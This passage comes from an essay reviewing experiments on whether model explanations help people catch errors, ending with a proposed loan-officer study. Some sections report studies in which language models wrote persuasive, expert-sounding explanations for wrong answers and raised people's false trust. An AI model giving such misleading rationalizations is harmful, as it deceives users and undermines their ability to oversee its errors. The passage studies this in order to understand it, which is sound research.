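Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Seeing the coefficients did not stop people from correcting the mistakes this time, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask for early estimates, and the harmful effect returned. It essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

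The results support Gilpin and colleagues' expectation that a short, accurate description helps people anticipate a system, but they also suggest that someone who can see how a model works and predict it well may still fail to notice its errors. Rudin could reply that the main benefit comes from examining a model before using it, as the researchers did when they read the coefficients to work out which apartments would lead the model to make wrong predictions. The bank's auditor could examine the four-parameter sum in the same way, while a loan officer might do better to assess each file before seeing the score. The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, so professionals may behave differently.

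### Full explanations, at the reader's pace

In a study of a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues found that longer explanations generally helped people more than shorter ones, even though extra information might distract them. They gave each of 17 people one of four sets of explanations, which varied in soundness (how truthful each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). After each of up to eight songs, a researcher asked why the system had recommended it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

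Three of the four best scores, including the highest at 8.4, came from people who received explanations that were both very sound and very complete. Most people who received explanations with medium levels of both scored poorly, although the researchers had expected this to be the best compromise. Explanations with high soundness and low completeness also led to some of the worst scores.

One group received a complete account that replaced the recommender's 100 decision trees with a single one-question tree. Its members gave the three lowest trust ratings. Their distrust was justified, though they also wrongly thought the account left things out. Yet they were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort. Every participant at some point assumed the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, despite a full list of its inputs.

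Each group had only four or five people, so these findings are suggestive at best. The scores also measured how well people could describe the recommender, and nobody had to predict its next song. But the study challenges the assumption that ordinary users always need a simple explanation, and it fits Gilpin and colleagues' demand for completeness better than a preference for short answers.

The results may differ from those of the apartment experiments partly because people received the information differently. Kulesza's participants had sessions of up to two hours in which a researcher kept asking them to explain the system. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people coped with much more detail when they could open it step by step. When they received all of it at once, their critiques were not consistently better than those of people who saw only summaries.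 People preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them, but that is a poor reason to think the summaries contained enough information. Giving detail step by step is closer to Miller's view of explanation as a conversation, and the explanation can still be complete.

### Accepting advice because it comes with reasons

A loan officer who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the model's recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations when the model was more accurate than the people using it. In one test with house prices, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's own estimates were off by $200,000. Anything that makes people defer to such a model will improve their estimates,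 even if it teaches them nothing.

Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received advice saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words or reasons written by an expert as an explanation.

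For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights supporting the answer reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Someone who accepts one more correct answer and one more incorrect answer gets the same total score but has become worse at catching errors.

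Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about them, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent compared with confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have made them more skeptical of the system.

Approval was again a poor guide to whether explanations improved accuracy. For beer reviews, 70 percent of people found the system's help useful when an expert had written the explanations and added a counterargument in doubtful cases, compared with 57 percent when they saw only the system's confidence. Yet the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. This counts against measuring rationalizations by satisfaction. It is weaker evidence against faithful explanations, because the expert had not looked at how the system reached its answers.

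Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. Over-reliance could therefore last longer in a bank than in this experiment.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Language models can supply fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models to convince readers of wrong answers to commonsense questions, chosen to be only slightly worse than the right ones. People rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5. Because the models were told to persuade, the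 results are better evidence of what they can do on request than of how they explain their own answers.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, included right answers as well. They collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), from people who read GPT-4o's arguments for an answer, against it, or both. The table gives the average ratings for 50 questions from the commonsense test that includes the hamburger question. The ratings for answers without any argument come from an earlier study.

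| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Palta and colleagues found that every kind of argument made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even arguments in favor of right answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because readers began to doubt an obvious answer when somebody defended it. But they measured ratings rather than decisions, and on average people still rated the right answers higher than the wrong ones.

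In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who changes only the explanation of a system's wrong answer. More than 200 participants reported trusting these misleading explanations almost as much as ordinary explanations of correct answers. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. People were most vulnerable on harder questions and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined judge would be similarly vulnerable.

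*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning, summaries of that reasoning, and explanations written after the answer can all make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of an answer produced the least false trust, and people still detected errors well. However, people who were familiar with a problem got the most help from the written reasoning or its summary.

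In contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations from language models raised accuracy by 28.97 percent and confidence by 24.73 percent in a study with 20 volunteers and 12 questions about evaluating trust. Such an overall gain in accuracy could come from people checking the model's advice better or from agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. Separate results for right and wrong advice would distinguish the two.

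### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues draw on several of these studies to argue that explanations should be not only faithful but also actionable, which means helping people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. A faithful explanation may be too technical to use, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

They suggest that language models could put the results of more faithful methods into plain words, with a check that the wording adds or drops no causal claims. They also propose that a model give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

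This second proposal seems to need less faithfulness than their concession implies. The doctor can check the evidence against the patient's record, whatever led the model to mention it. Likewise, a loan officer who reads "Your debt is too high for your income" can treat it as an argument and look up both figures, whereas the applicant relies on it as a statement about the bank's model. But such arguments can help with a case without helping anyone supervise the model. If the model used the postcode, the officer may find the debt worrying, approve the refusal and never discover that the postcode caused it.

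Herrewijnen and colleagues have not tested their proposals. They recommend experiments that compare decisions made with and without self-explanations and measure accuracy, time, workload and how often people override good advice. They also want experts to judge explanations in their own field, because technical language may impress a layperson even when a doctor would see a mistake.

### An experiment to separate the positions

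To find out whether faithful explanations help people decide, researchers would have to vary how faithful the explanations are while keeping them equally convincing. A bank could train a network to rely on postcodes in a known way, then ask loan officers to assess old applications from people who received loans, because the bank knows whether they repaid. The researchers would choose cases on which the officers and the network are about equally accurate, and include many that the network gets wrong.

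Each officer would see the network's verdict and confidence. The first group would see nothing more. The second would also read an accurate sentence about the postcode, and the third an equally polished but false sentence about debt. The fourth would use a transparent model that gives the same verdicts on these cases, with its coefficients visible. All the officers would predict the verdicts on edited applications, mark the verdicts they think are wrong, make their own decisions and rate the help they received.

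If the accurate sentence helped officers catch more wrong verdicts than the false one did, there would be a practical reason to demand faithful explanations. If both sentences made officers accept more verdicts, right and wrong alike, the bank would do better to show only the confidence. If officers with the transparent model caught the most mistakes, that would support Rudin's position. If they only predicted its verdicts better, the result of the apartment experiments would extend to professionals. If the accurate sentence didn't improve any officer's decisions but led an auditor to the rule about postcodes, the case for faithful explanations would rest on their value to auditors, and the bank would need a different reason to show them to loan officers.
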